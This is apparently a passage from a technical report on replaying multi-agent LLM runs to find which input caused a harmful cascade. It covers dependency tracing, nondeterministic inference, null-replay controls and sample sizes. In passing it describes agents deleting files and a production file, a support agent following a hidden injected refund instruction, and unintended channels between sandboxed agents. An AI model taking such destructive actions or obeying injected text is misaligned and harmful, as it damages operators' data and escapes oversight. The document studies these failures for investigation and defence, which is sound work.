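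Later steps can also cancel a change. Khanzadeh replaced the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and let the agent continue. In an audit of 30 runs, about 77% ended with essentially the same answer. The agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. Khanzadeh interprets this as evidence that the written reasoning does not drive the answer, but the result also fits successful correction. The experiment again involved one agent, but an agent that checks other agents' claims could dampen a cascade in the same way. A frozen replay would leave out that agent's new response.

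There is much less evidence from agents that interact. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played ten rounds of two-choice games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In some games each agent sent the other a sentence before every round, and in others they could not communicate. Without messages, agents switched their choice from one round to the next 63.8% of the time on average. Messages reduced this to 18.9%, and the drop for the model Granite 3.3 8B was 73.5 percentage points.

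They also ran a frozen version, in which they took recorded games with messages, removed the partner's latest message, left the rest of the history unchanged and recalculated the probability of each choice. For Granite, the latest message increased expected switching by 0.75 points. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the reduction was 12.9 points in the frozen version and 83.2 points in full games.

This contrast does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the full games without messages had none from the start, while the frozen version removed only one at a time. Lorè and colleagues think that Granite's large effect probably depends on earlier messages and on how the interaction builds up, which would fit the argument for re-running. Testing this would require removing the same message twice, once with the later rounds frozen and once with both agents playing them again.

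### When one participant cannot be run again

Sometimes an investigator has to freeze recorded messages. If a person wrote half of the messages, nobody can send that person back to the saved point with their memory of the conversation erased. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept every recorded user message and changed only what the model had said, a design that suits such logs.

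Their users were simulated by a program that gave a model its task piece by piece, choosing and rephrasing each piece according to the conversation so far. Each conversation involved one model under test, and the study covered five models and six kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and summarising. Afterwards, Li and colleagues replaced all of the model's replies before the last one with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the last one again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but many individual results changed in both directions. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

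They then replaced one reply at a time and let the model write all its later replies again, with the user's messages still frozen. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although on average 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation made no difference. The 63.7% is somewhat high because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly and tried about six replacements in each, so a few would have improved by luck. When they ran 60 of the strongest replacements two more times, 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

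The design can show that a model's earlier words affected its later answers, given what the user wrote. It cannot show how the conversation would have gone, because a user who read different replies might have written something else, and Li and colleagues exclude this from the effects they define. Mahale's check helps us judge how serious the omission is. The simulated user mostly passed on parts of a task that existed before the conversation began, and would probably have sent much the same messages after reading "Acknowledged". But a person would not have written "use the second option you listed" if the model had listed no options.

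If a cascade includes a person, the investigator can re-run all the downstream agents, keep the person's messages, and report the result as the effect of N given what the person wrote. The result becomes hard to interpret once one of those messages responds to something missing from the replay. For example, if a project manager wrote "yes, go ahead" because of agent 1's post, and agent 1 posts nothing in the replay, keeping the manager's reply would give the agents permission for a clean-up that nobody had proposed.

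## Tracing which agents were downstream

Before re-running the downstream agents, the investigator must identify them. In the three-agent example, the rules make this obvious. But a real group may exchange thousands of messages through boards, files and memories, so the investigator needs a systematic way to follow the removed input through the log.

### From the log to a list of calls

The usual tool is a dependency graph, a diagram with arrows from each message or file to the agents that read it, and from each agent to whatever it wrote. In the example, N has arrows to agents 1 and 2, agent 1's post has arrows to agents 2 and 3, and agent 2's post has an arrow to agent 3.

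1. Build the graph from the log. For every call to a model, draw an arrow from each item in its input and an arrow to each item it wrote.
2. Mark N as changed and put every call that read it on a list.
3. Take the earliest call on the list and run it again with its new input.
4. Compare the new output with the recorded one.
5. If they differ, mark the output as changed and add the calls that read it to the list. If they match, add nothing.
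6. Go back to step 3 until the list is empty.

The calls have to run in time order because agent 2 read both N and agent 1's post. An investigator who started with agent 2 would have to run it again as soon as agent 1 wrote something new.

An agent becomes downstream when it reads N, so anything it wrote earlier stays as it was. After that, one changed message affects the input of nearly every later call, because the software usually sends the agent's earlier text back to the model each time. *CausalFlow* makes this assumption for a single agent, treating each step as dependent on all the steps before it. The same assumption is safe for a group, but it soon marks every agent as downstream. In a chat that all agents read, a single changed reply is enough to do this.

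*GRADE* (2026), a proposed format for recording agent runs, links steps both by the order in which they happened and by what each step used. Each usage link carries a grade for how it is known. According to the paper, a graph that assumes every step used the full history mostly restates how long the run was. Removal replay needs a record only of what agents read, not of what they relied on, because the re-run shows whether reading it made a difference.

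### Retro and DARE

Computer security researchers developed this kind of procedure to clean up after break-ins. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presented Retro, a system that undoes an attacker's actions on a Linux computer while preserving later legitimate work.

During normal operation, Retro takes regular snapshots of files and logs the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as reading or writing a file. It uses these records to build an "action history graph" of files, running programs and the actions that connect them. Once an administrator has found the attacker's first action, Retro restores the affected files to an earlier snapshot and replaces the action with one that does nothing. It then goes through the later actions in time order and re-runs only those whose inputs are no longer equivalent to the originals.

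Kim and colleagues illustrate the skipping with an attacker, Eve, who adds an account for herself to the password file. The administrator later adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. Removing Eve's line changes the file and so could affect every program that read it, but the login program used only Alice's entry. Retro re-executes the small function that looks up this entry, gets the same result and skips the rest of the login.

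In a test where an attacker had changed the administrator's password, checks like this reduced the number of programs that Retro had to repair from 430 to 1. When the attacker had instead replaced the login program itself, Retro had to repair 530 programs with or without the checks, because the change had affected them all.

Kim and colleagues tested ten scenarios, including two attacks they had recorded on a decoy machine. Retro handled six without the user's help. In two, the user had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the other two, the user had to redo some operations by hand. Logging slowed the computer by 35–127% and took up 4–150 GB a day. The low figures come from a website for submitting conference papers, and the high ones from workloads that make requests to the operating system almost constantly.

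Linux gives each new account a number, and in these tests Alice's number depended on whether Eve's account already existed. Without Eve, Alice would have received a different number, and Retro would have had to re-execute her whole session because of this arbitrary detail. Kim and colleagues therefore made Retro try her original number first. The same problem occurs in groups of agents, for example when an agent names its files "report 2" or "report 3" according to what is already in the folder.

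*Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, 2012) extends Retro to several machines. Each machine keeps its own graph, and a random token identifies each network connection so that DARE can match its two ends. During a repair, DARE compares the bytes a program now sends with those it sent originally. While they match, DARE plays back the recorded replies and leaves the other machine alone. When they differ, it starts a repair on that machine too.

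In a test on two machines, ten legitimate users and one attacker logged in. The repair took 3.7 seconds when DARE had to restart the login service from the beginning. It took 0.44 seconds when the service had marked when it was idle, so DARE could start from the last idle point before the attack.

Retro could restart a program only from its beginning, because saving a program's state partway through is difficult. Agents are easier to restart because language models keep no state between calls. An investigator can restart an agent before any call by giving the model the text it received at that point and restoring the agent's files and tools.

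### When the trace can stop

Retro saves work on the assumption that a program with equivalent inputs would have done the same thing. Language models sample their replies, so agent 1 might write "clean up the old files" in the recorded run and "please delete anything outdated" in the replay. A byte comparison would show a change in almost every message, and the trace would then include the whole group even in a null replay.

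To stop a trace early, the investigator has to compare the meanings of the original and replayed messages. They might sort messages into fixed categories, such as "advises deletion" and "does not", or ask another model whether two messages would lead a reader to do the same thing. Either test can report a change where there is none, which wastes a re-run, or miss a real change, which ends the trace before the rest of the effect is found. For example, "clean up the old files" and "clean up the old files once Maria has checked them" are similar sentences that could have opposite results.

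The risk of missing a change grows along a chain of agents. If a test misses a real change 5% of the time, independently at each agent, the probability that ten tests in a row all detect it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It is therefore better to re-run an agent in doubtful cases. Comparing an agent's whole input rather than one message at a time also helps, since several small changes may matter together.

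Even a perfect test leaves the question of what to copy when the trace stops. Suppose that in a removal replay both agents post the same advice as before. A rule like Retro's would skip agent 3 and copy the recorded deletion. But agent 3 deletes files only 80% of the time after two posts, and the investigator chose this run precisely because it had done so. Both agents post in 6% of removal replays, so copying raises the deletion rate from 0.099 to

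0.099 + 0.06 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.111

The error is much larger in null replays. Nothing has changed there, so the rule would skip all three agents and give a deletion rate of 100% instead of 65%.

If a replay uses fresh randomness, the investigator can reuse an average from earlier replays, but not the outcome of one run. For example, if agent 3 deletes files 80% of the time after two particular posts in the null replays, that rate also applies when a removal replay produces the same two posts. The investigator can copy a recorded outcome only if the replay also reuses the random draws that produced it. They can keep the recorded messages of agents that N could not have reached, as long as they also keep them in the null replays. The result then holds for runs in which those agents wrote those messages.

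Some methods for repairing agents skip more than this. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes one that starts from a memory already known to be wrong, traces its effects, filters out any with independent, trusted support, and re-runs the rest.

Such filtering makes sense if the goal is a correct answer, but it can hide an effect in a causal test. If agent 1's post came from an independent source, the post would support agent 2's advice, but N's direct effect on that advice would still be 30 percentage points.

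*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) compared two ways of updating an agent's decisions after a fact had changed. One was full recomputation, and the other was selective repair, which used a graph of the data fields the agent had read. On 60 workflows, each run twice, selective repair with the best version of the graph gave fully correct plans every time with the model gpt-6.1-sol, as did full recomputation, and cut the total cost by an estimated 4.0%. With gpt-6-luna, selective repair was correct in 84.8% of cases and full recomputation in 99.6%.

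### Readers and messages that are not in the log

The recorded graph contains only what the agents read and wrote while N was there. Without the note, agent 1 might ask a fourth agent for the disk figures, although the two had no contact in the recorded run. Retinraj similarly found that graphs built from what agents had read could leave out alternatives they had never looked at. An agent might accept the first supplier's price and never open the second supplier's offer. The second offer would matter if the first price rose, but the graph has no arrow from it.

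Retro deals with part of this problem by updating an action's connections before re-executing it. If a program originally looked for a missing file and the repair restores it, Retro adds a connection from the file to the program, but it never removes old connections. DARE can cancel a network connection or change what a program sent over it, but it cannot add a new network connection during a repair. That would be a serious limitation with agents, which can easily write to somebody new.

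The recorded graph is therefore only a starting set, and the investigator has to extend it during the replay by adding the recipients of each new message. The log also needs to include searches that found nothing, because an agent that checked the board and saw no new posts has to run again if the replay puts a post there.

New messages also have no recorded time, so the investigator has to decide whether another agent reads the board before or after they arrive. Even when both runs contain the same calls, a change in their order can be hard to detect. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that has this weakness. The tool lets developers test a change to an agent's software against a past incident. It records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision that the developer has marked in the code.

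In what Chawla and Koul call a cut-point replay, the developer chooses which of these calls to run live, and Chronicle supplies the others from the record. In one of their test incidents, an agent deleted a production file. The replay keeps the model's recorded request and runs a new version of the deletion tool to see whether it blocks the deletion. Keeping the request fixed is right here because the replay tests how the tool responds to that request.

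Chronicle supplies recorded outputs by name and number, so the third call to a tool receives that tool's third recorded output. If the replay makes more or fewer calls than the recording, Chronicle stops with an error. This catches an extra loop or a missing retry, but not a change of order that leaves the counts the same. Suppose an agent used one file tool to open the disk report and then the backup list, but opens them in the opposite order in the replay. When it asks for the backup list, it will receive the disk report. Chawla and Koul suggest a fingerprint that depends on the order of the calls, but the version of Chronicle they tested does not have one. If the developer forgot to mark a call, it runs live and the check does not cover it.

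The tool gave the expected result on all six test incidents, but each had only three steps and used simulated models, with no interaction between agents. The recording overhead is more encouraging, at 23 microseconds per call, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. Logging that would considerably slow an ordinary program may be barely noticeable in one that calls a language model.

### Channels that nobody intended

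A graph can also lack arrows because the operators do not know a channel exists. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for such channels at Tencent's Zhuque Lab after reports that OpenAI agents had coordinated on message boards. They examined 14 agent-testing set-ups from 15 public code repositories. Such tests often give each agent its own task and container (an isolated software environment), so the runs appear separate.

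One of the set-ups was mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, which put its containers on the same internal network by default. Wu and colleagues started a small service in one container and tried to read its data from another. Three freshly generated markers arrived intact, although the containers shared no files. The transfer failed when they turned off the receiving container's network. A different system, Harbor, gave each session its own network, and a direct read between two sessions also failed.

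Wu and colleagues also found possible links outside the network. Some web-browsing tests use the same site and accounts for several agents, so something one agent writes there may still be present when another arrives, even if their runs do not overlap. In the scoring software of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, different attempts at a task could share a workspace and overwrite each other's files.

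The container test involved no language model, and the researchers supplied the network address, so it shows that a path existed but not that any agent would find or use it. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish the paths along which information could travel from the contacts in which an agent actually took something in. An investigator needs to map both. The log records the contacts, while network settings, shared accounts and file permissions show the possible paths. An agent belongs on the list of downstream agents if it was within reach of N and its log is too sparse to rule out contact.

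A missing arrow has the same effect as a frozen message. If the log doesn't show that agent 2 read agent 1's post, the investigator will leave the old post in agent 2's prompt. In the example, that mistake reduced N's apparent effect from 0.551 to 0.393.

To look for missing arrows, the investigator can put a unique random string into the harmless note that replaces N, then search the other agents' inputs for it. This finds copies but not paraphrases. The investigator can also re-run some agents that the graph shows as not downstream of N. If their behavior differs between removal and null replays by more than chance would explain, the graph is incomplete.

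### People, websites, deletions and withdrawn models

When a repair changed what a program sent to the outside world, Retro gave the administrator three choices: ignore the change, send the new data and wait for a reply, or redo the exchange by hand. Someone investigating agents has similar options, but the result means something different under each one.

If a person took part, the replay can either keep their original messages or have a language model play them. The model can respond to new messages, but the result then depends on how closely its responses resemble the real person's.

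A live website will probably have changed since the recorded run. Saved pages can replace it as long as the agent makes the same requests, much as DARE plays back recorded replies. If the agent requests a page that wasn't saved, the investigator needs an archived copy of the site or a simulation. The investigator needs to use the same substitute in the null replays.

For actions that cannot be undone, Mahale proposes that developers label every tool in advance as free of side effects, safe to repeat, reversible or unsafe. A replay must block any call to an unsafe tool and record that it did so. Without that record, the runs that matter most, those that reached the dangerous action, could drop out of the results. In the example, agent 3 can work on a copy of the files. If the investigator only needs to know whether agent 3 tries to delete them, the run can stop at the attempt. But if other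 agents would have reacted to the loss, the copy has to behave like the real storage.

Withdrawn models are perhaps the hardest case. A newer model can replace the old one, but the replay then measures how the newer model responds to N. Null replays can partly check whether the newer model is a good substitute. If it almost never deletes the files even with N present, it is a poor one, but a model that deletes them as often as the old one did might still react differently when N is missing. Keeping a copy of the original model avoids the problem, but only the company that owns the model can do this unless its weights are published.

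### What to log, and what EU law requires

Mahale sets out twelve requirements for records that would let someone determine afterwards which part of an AI system caused a decision. Nine of them concern what the record of a run must contain.

| What to record | Use in a replay |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps and whose output each step used | Building the graph |
| The type of each step, such as a model call, tool call or memory read | Deciding how to re-run it |
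| Full inputs and outputs, or fingerprints of them with the content kept elsewhere | Comparing old and new messages |
| A fixed rule for the outcome that does not use a model | Keeping a judge's randomness out of the result |
| The key that produced each random draw | Reusing the draw |
| The probabilities from which the model sampled | Coupling the draws of two runs more closely |
| The versions of the model and software, and the hardware | Telling the effect of removal from that of a different computer system |
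| The safety label of each tool | Avoiding a repeat of the harm |
| Whatever the tools read from outside, with the time | Restoring the same conditions |

The other three requirements are to keep the logs as long as the technical documentation, to settle who holds which part when several companies are involved, and to report the direction of each effect and any cases left out. Mahale points out that the random keys cost nothing if developers plan for them, but developers can't add them afterwards. The sampling probabilities are the most expensive item. No provider has yet tried to meet the specification.

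Mahale asks for a record of the one earlier step whose output each step used. Interacting agents need a somewhat fuller record, because an agent may read dozens of messages before a single call, and the log should list them all. Current tools fall short of this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, finds that they often record sources or tool calls, but that methods for following influence and tracing information between agents remain fragmented.

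Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in the official text on EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. The stated reasons for the delay are that standards were late and national authorities were set up late. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

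The duty will not guarantee a log good enough for a replay. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring by both the provider and the organisation using the system. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, so other providers could comply without recording which agent read which message. A European standard on logging may add detail. Mahale notes that public consultation on a draft ran until 20 August 2026.

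Mahale also points to a mismatch between this timetable and the duty to investigate. Since 2 August 2026, providers of high-risk systems have had to investigate serious incidents. Before informing the authorities, they may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The logs needed for such an investigation are not yet compulsory. Once they are, they must be kept for at least six months, compared with ten years for the technical documentation. A team of agents that tidies a company's files would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator would have to choose to keep the necessary records.

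## Sampled messages and repeated fresh runs

Once the investigator has restored the saved point and identified the downstream agents, they can run the system again, but it will not follow the same course each time. In the example, restarting with N in place leads to deletion 65% of the time. Much of this variation comes from random sampling of the models' words, and the servers that run the models and the timing of the agents' messages add more.

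### Why the same starting point gives different runs

A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks an unlikely token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt often gives different answers even then. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

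The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives results identical to the last bit. This is evidence against a common theory that the order varies because the processor's many cores finish at unpredictable times.

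A server processes requests from many users together in batches of varying size. Its kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently for large and small batches, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities at a busy hour than at night. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output depends on that token.

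A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on how many others it processes alongside it. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of these kernels.

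Fixing the kernels is not always enough, because the software also chooses among kernels according to the batch. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running the popular program SGLang, and its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. They also note that a server may group its sums differently for text it has read and text it has just written, which matters because a replay may feed an agent its own earlier messages as input. *Vosti* (2026) adds that a continuation can depend on whether the server kept its intermediate results from earlier text or computed them again. The probabilities in a replay can therefore differ slightly even when an investigator restores every word the agent read.

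With several agents, timing matters too. Suppose agent 2 happens to check the board before agent 1 has posted. Agent 2 then reads only N and gives the advice with probability 0.50 instead of 0.90. If agent 1 behaves as before, the chance of deletion is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.522

compared with 0.650 in the usual order. No agent has changed, and N is still there. A slow reply from a server could be enough to cause this.

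### What deterministic servers can and cannot do

An investigator who controls the servers can now remove much of the numerical variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the approach from the Thinking Machines article. vLLM, the other widely used serving program, has a batch-invariant mode that users can turn on with a single setting. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta, but its developers have tested it on dozens of open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. The mode also works above temperature zero if the user supplies a seed, the number that starts the sampler's random sequence. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request.

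Xin and colleagues found that the two programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token in their deterministic modes as in normal operation. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long after they tuned it to the expected traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of eleven simultaneous requests required deterministic output, the whole batch slowed by 56%, and suggests this may be why people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification. Removal replay is a kind of debugging, so a slow server may be acceptable, but the recorded run probably took place on an ordinary server.

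Outside users of commercial models have much less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers a seed and a code that identifies the current configuration of its systems, but promises only "(mostly) deterministic" output. Microsoft warns that answers, particularly long ones, can vary even when the seed and code both match. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company's newer interface had no seed. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that this Anthropic model ignores temperature settings, so users cannot set the temperature to zero.

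Shah reports how often a replayed agent takes the same action as in the recording, rather than assuming it will. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time.

Temperature zero would be a poor choice for a removal replay, even if it made every run identical, because it changes how the agents behave. Suppose it made each agent in the example always take its more likely action. With N, agents 1 and 2 would both post, and agent 3 would delete the files every time. Without N, agents 1 and 2 would stay silent and the files would always survive. N's effect would appear to be 100 percentage points, although it is 55 at the temperature the agents used. The investigator should keep the original sampling settings and average over many runs. Small numerical differences matter little in such an average if they affect the runs with and without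 N alike.

### Why the recorded run cannot be the control

Suppose agents 1 and 2 had also read a note about a change of meeting room, and the note had no effect on what they did. An investigator removes the meeting-room note, keeps N, and runs the system 100 times with fresh randomness. About 65 runs end in deletion. The files were deleted in the recorded run, so removing the note seems to have prevented deletion in about a third of the new runs.

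The recorded run is a biased baseline because the investigator chose it for its bad ending, whereas fresh runs can end well or badly. Comparing against the recorded run also inflates the effect of notes that do matter, so N would seem to account for 90 points instead of 55. The error grows as the harm gets rarer. If agents delete the files in only one run in a hundred, removing any irrelevant sentence will seem to prevent 99% of deletions.

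Trying several removals once each is hardly better. Because the files survive 35% of the time even after a useless removal, an investigator who tries five useless ones has an 88% chance (1 − 0.65⁵) of seeing at least one appear to work.

The remedy is to compare the removal replays with null replays as the control, so that both sides are fresh runs. Both must start from the same point, because a later restart keeps more of the original run's bad luck. The table shows this for the example, with N present throughout.

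| Null replay starts just before | Kept from the recorded run | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | no posts | 0.650 |
| Agent 2 acts | agent 1's post | 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.760 |
| Agent 3 acts | both posts | 0.800 |

If the removal replays start before agent 1 reads N but the null replays start after agent 1 has posted, the apparent effect is 0.760 − 0.099 = 0.661 instead of 0.551.

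The two sets of runs also need the same conditions. If the null replays ran on a fast server where agent 1 usually posted first, and the replays without the meeting-room note ran on a slow one where agent 2 read the board first, the deletion rate would fall from 0.650 to 0.522. The harmless note would then seem to raise the deletion rate by 13 percentage points. Companies also update their models without renaming them. Alternating null and removal replays is therefore safer than finishing one set before starting the other. But if removing a note changes the order in which agents act, that change is part of the note's effect, and the investigator should not restore the old order.

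### How redrawing one step redraws the rest

Shah's Causal Agent Replay is a method for finding which of an agent's own steps caused a failure. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, makes the payment and writes a confirmation. The payment is the harmful action, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. To find that step, Shah goes back to each step in turn, has the same model choose again, runs the agent to the end several times and compares the results with the recorded outcome.

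The difficulty is that redrawing one step also means redrawing every later one. Suppose a fourth agent had posted a greeting before agent 1 read N, and nobody reacted to it. If the investigator redraws the greeting and runs everything after it, the chance of deletion is 0.650, which is 0.350 below the recorded outcome. Redrawing agent 1's post also gives 0.650, because agents 1, 2 and 3 all act afresh in both cases, so the greeting appears to matter exactly as much as the post.

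Mahale proved that this can happen in every run of a system. The proof uses the artificial chain of a retrieval and a tool call, which now count equally towards the score, and adds a step that affects nothing just before each. In a run that scored 1, redrawing the useless first step lowered the average score by 0.50, and so did redrawing the retrieval. Redrawing the useless third step and redrawing the tool call each lowered it by 0.05. The values differ in other runs, but each useless step always has the same effect as the step after it, so no cut-off on effect size can separate the two.

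Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, picks the latest step at which redrawing, or letting the agent choose again, can still save the run. A step qualifies if the confidence interval for the effect of redrawing it excludes zero. In a test on an artificial three-step system in which Shah had made the middle step decisive, the rule picked that step, and redrawing later steps had no significant effect.

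For the three agents, the rule would normally pick agent 3, because redrawing only its decision saves the files 20% of the time. If agent 3 always deleted the files after two posts, redrawing its decision would change nothing, so the rule would pick agent 2. Even if the true rate is 20%, with only ten replays there is an 11% chance that agent 3 deletes the files every time, and the investigator would then wrongly conclude that the outcome was settled before agent 3 acted.

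Mahale tried the rule on 60 runs of the chain, and it picked the tool call every time. Mahale's own measure, which reuses the random draws of the original run, picked the retrieval in 52. Mahale considers neither answer wrong. The rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while the other measure finds the step whose own action made the difference.

A removal replay avoids the problem more simply. The null replays redraw the same later steps as the removal replays, so the redrawing affects both rates equally. If the investigator removes the greeting, both rates are 0.650 and the effect is zero. The investigator needs no separate rule to discount the effect of redrawing, though chance will still make the two measured rates differ a little.

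### Null replays in two experiments

*ReplayRCA* examined 62 failures by agents that handled refunds, product recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. As a baseline, the researchers chose a step at random, made the agent repeat its original action there, and let it continue five times. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations, although nothing had changed. As a control, they subtracted the success rate of a second set of such replays from the same step, which removed the apparent recovery and left −0.6 percentage points.

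The 27.7% is surprisingly high, given that the researchers had selected failures that seemed stable. They had restarted 143 runs five times each from the agent's first irreversible action, and kept failures only if at most 20% of the restarts succeeded and successes only if at least 80% did. That left 103 runs. The retained failures had an average success rate of 3.5%, far below the rate later found when restarting from random steps. A low recovery rate at one point in a run therefore does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere, which is another reason to start both sets of replays from the same point. The selection is sensible for a benchmark, but someone investigating an actual incident can't choose a stable one. The run in the three-agent example would probably have been excluded, since the files survive in 35% of null replays.

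Five continuations also give little evidence about any single failure. In one of the shop tasks, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Nine of the 13 models that tried to diagnose the failure corrected the email at step 43. For seven of those nine, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five in the control. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, while three of five did in the control, so it scored −60 points. But if the change had made no difference, three successes in ten runs would all fall in the same group of five one time in six.

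These errors largely cancel out in an average over 62 failures. Using one continuation instead of five changed a model's overall score by only 3.2 points on average. An investigator with one cascade can't average over many failures, and so needs many more than five runs.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used null replays with interacting agents. Seven agents played Werewolf, a game in which two secret werewolves try to survive the other players' votes. The players discuss their suspicions and vote by day, and some take secret actions at night. One player, the sheriff, sets the speaking order, so the order of messages depends partly on a model's choice. Li and colleagues recorded 30 games and saved the state at the start of each day. They then replayed the day with one player's speeches rewritten in simpler, more elaborate, blunter or friendlier language,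 without changing what the player claimed.

They also replayed each day twice with nothing rewritten, separately for the language and politeness experiments. In these controls, 14–16% of the other players' votes and 9–10% of night actions differed from the recorded game. The players' ratings of one another's reliability changed by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. Without these null replays, researchers could have attributed all of these differences to the new wording.

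Li and colleagues removed some noise from the comparison by saving every model reply made before the first rewritten speech and reusing it in both the control and the rewritten replays. From that speech onward, all the agents generated new replies. Reusing the earlier replies does not hide any of the effect, because the rewriting could not have influenced them.

Across 4,335 replays, Li and colleagues found that simple language changed 2.1 points more votes than the control and elaborate language 1.8 points more, but both intervals included zero. The differences were larger against a neutral paraphrase, at 4.2 and 3.9 points, partly because the paraphrase had by chance changed slightly fewer votes than the control. None of the differences remained significant after a correction for 15 comparisons. The correction is necessary because 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce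 at least one false positive more than half the time even if nothing had any effect. An investigator who checks deletions, emails and spending after removing a note faces the same problem, and should decide in advance which outcome counts.

The results that were not significant differ in how well they rule out an effect. The intervals for reliability ratings stayed within 0.03 points of zero, which is good evidence that the wording had no practical effect on those ratings. For votes, the interval for simple language against the control ran from −0.7 to +4.8 points, so a modest effect remains possible.

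### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the difference the investigator wants to detect. Let p₁ be the deletion rate in null replays and p₂ the rate in removal replays. A common approximation for the runs needed in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell 50% from 55%, the calculation is

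n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

and the investigator needs that many null replays and as many removal replays.

| Deletion in null replays | Deletion in removal replays | Runs in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10% | 9 |
| 65% | 50% | 167 |
| 65% | 60% | about 1,470 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,310 |

The approximation underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are very small. Fisher's exact test suits them better, and with it the first row still needs only about 13 runs in each set. That row covers the example, where removing N lowers deletion from 65% to just under 10%. An investigator who wants to estimate the size of the effect, not just detect it, needs more runs. With 100 in each set, the estimate for N would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

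Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula squares the difference. The last row shows that effects on rare harms are also hard to detect. Removing a note that doubles the risk of deletion from 1% to 2% could be well worthwhile, but showing that the note had this effect takes thousands of runs.

### Why runs count and agents do not

Agents in the same run read one another's messages, so their decisions are not independent observations. Ten runs with 100 agents each produce 1,000 decisions, but one persuasive post can push dozens of agents in a run the same way. If 60 agents follow that post, their decisions are evidence of one cascade, not of 60 independent reactions to N.

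The cost of counting agents can be calculated. If m agents in a run have an average correlation of ρ between their decisions, they carry about as much information as

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent agents. In null replays of the example, agents 1 and 2 both post 72% of the time. If they acted independently at the same individual rates, they would do so 0.80 × 0.82 = 66% of the time, and the correlation works out at about 0.42. With the same correlation among 100 agents, one run would be worth between two and three independent decisions, and ten runs about 23, not 1,000. A test that assumed 1,000 would give intervals more than six times too narrow, and would easily find effects that weren't there.

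The safe approach is to reduce each run to one number, such as whether the files were deleted or what share of the agents gave the advice, and compare those numbers across runs. More agents can make each run's number steadier, but they can't replace further runs. The runs must also be independent. If one replay leaves behind a file or memory entry that the next one reads, the two provide less evidence than two independent runs would.

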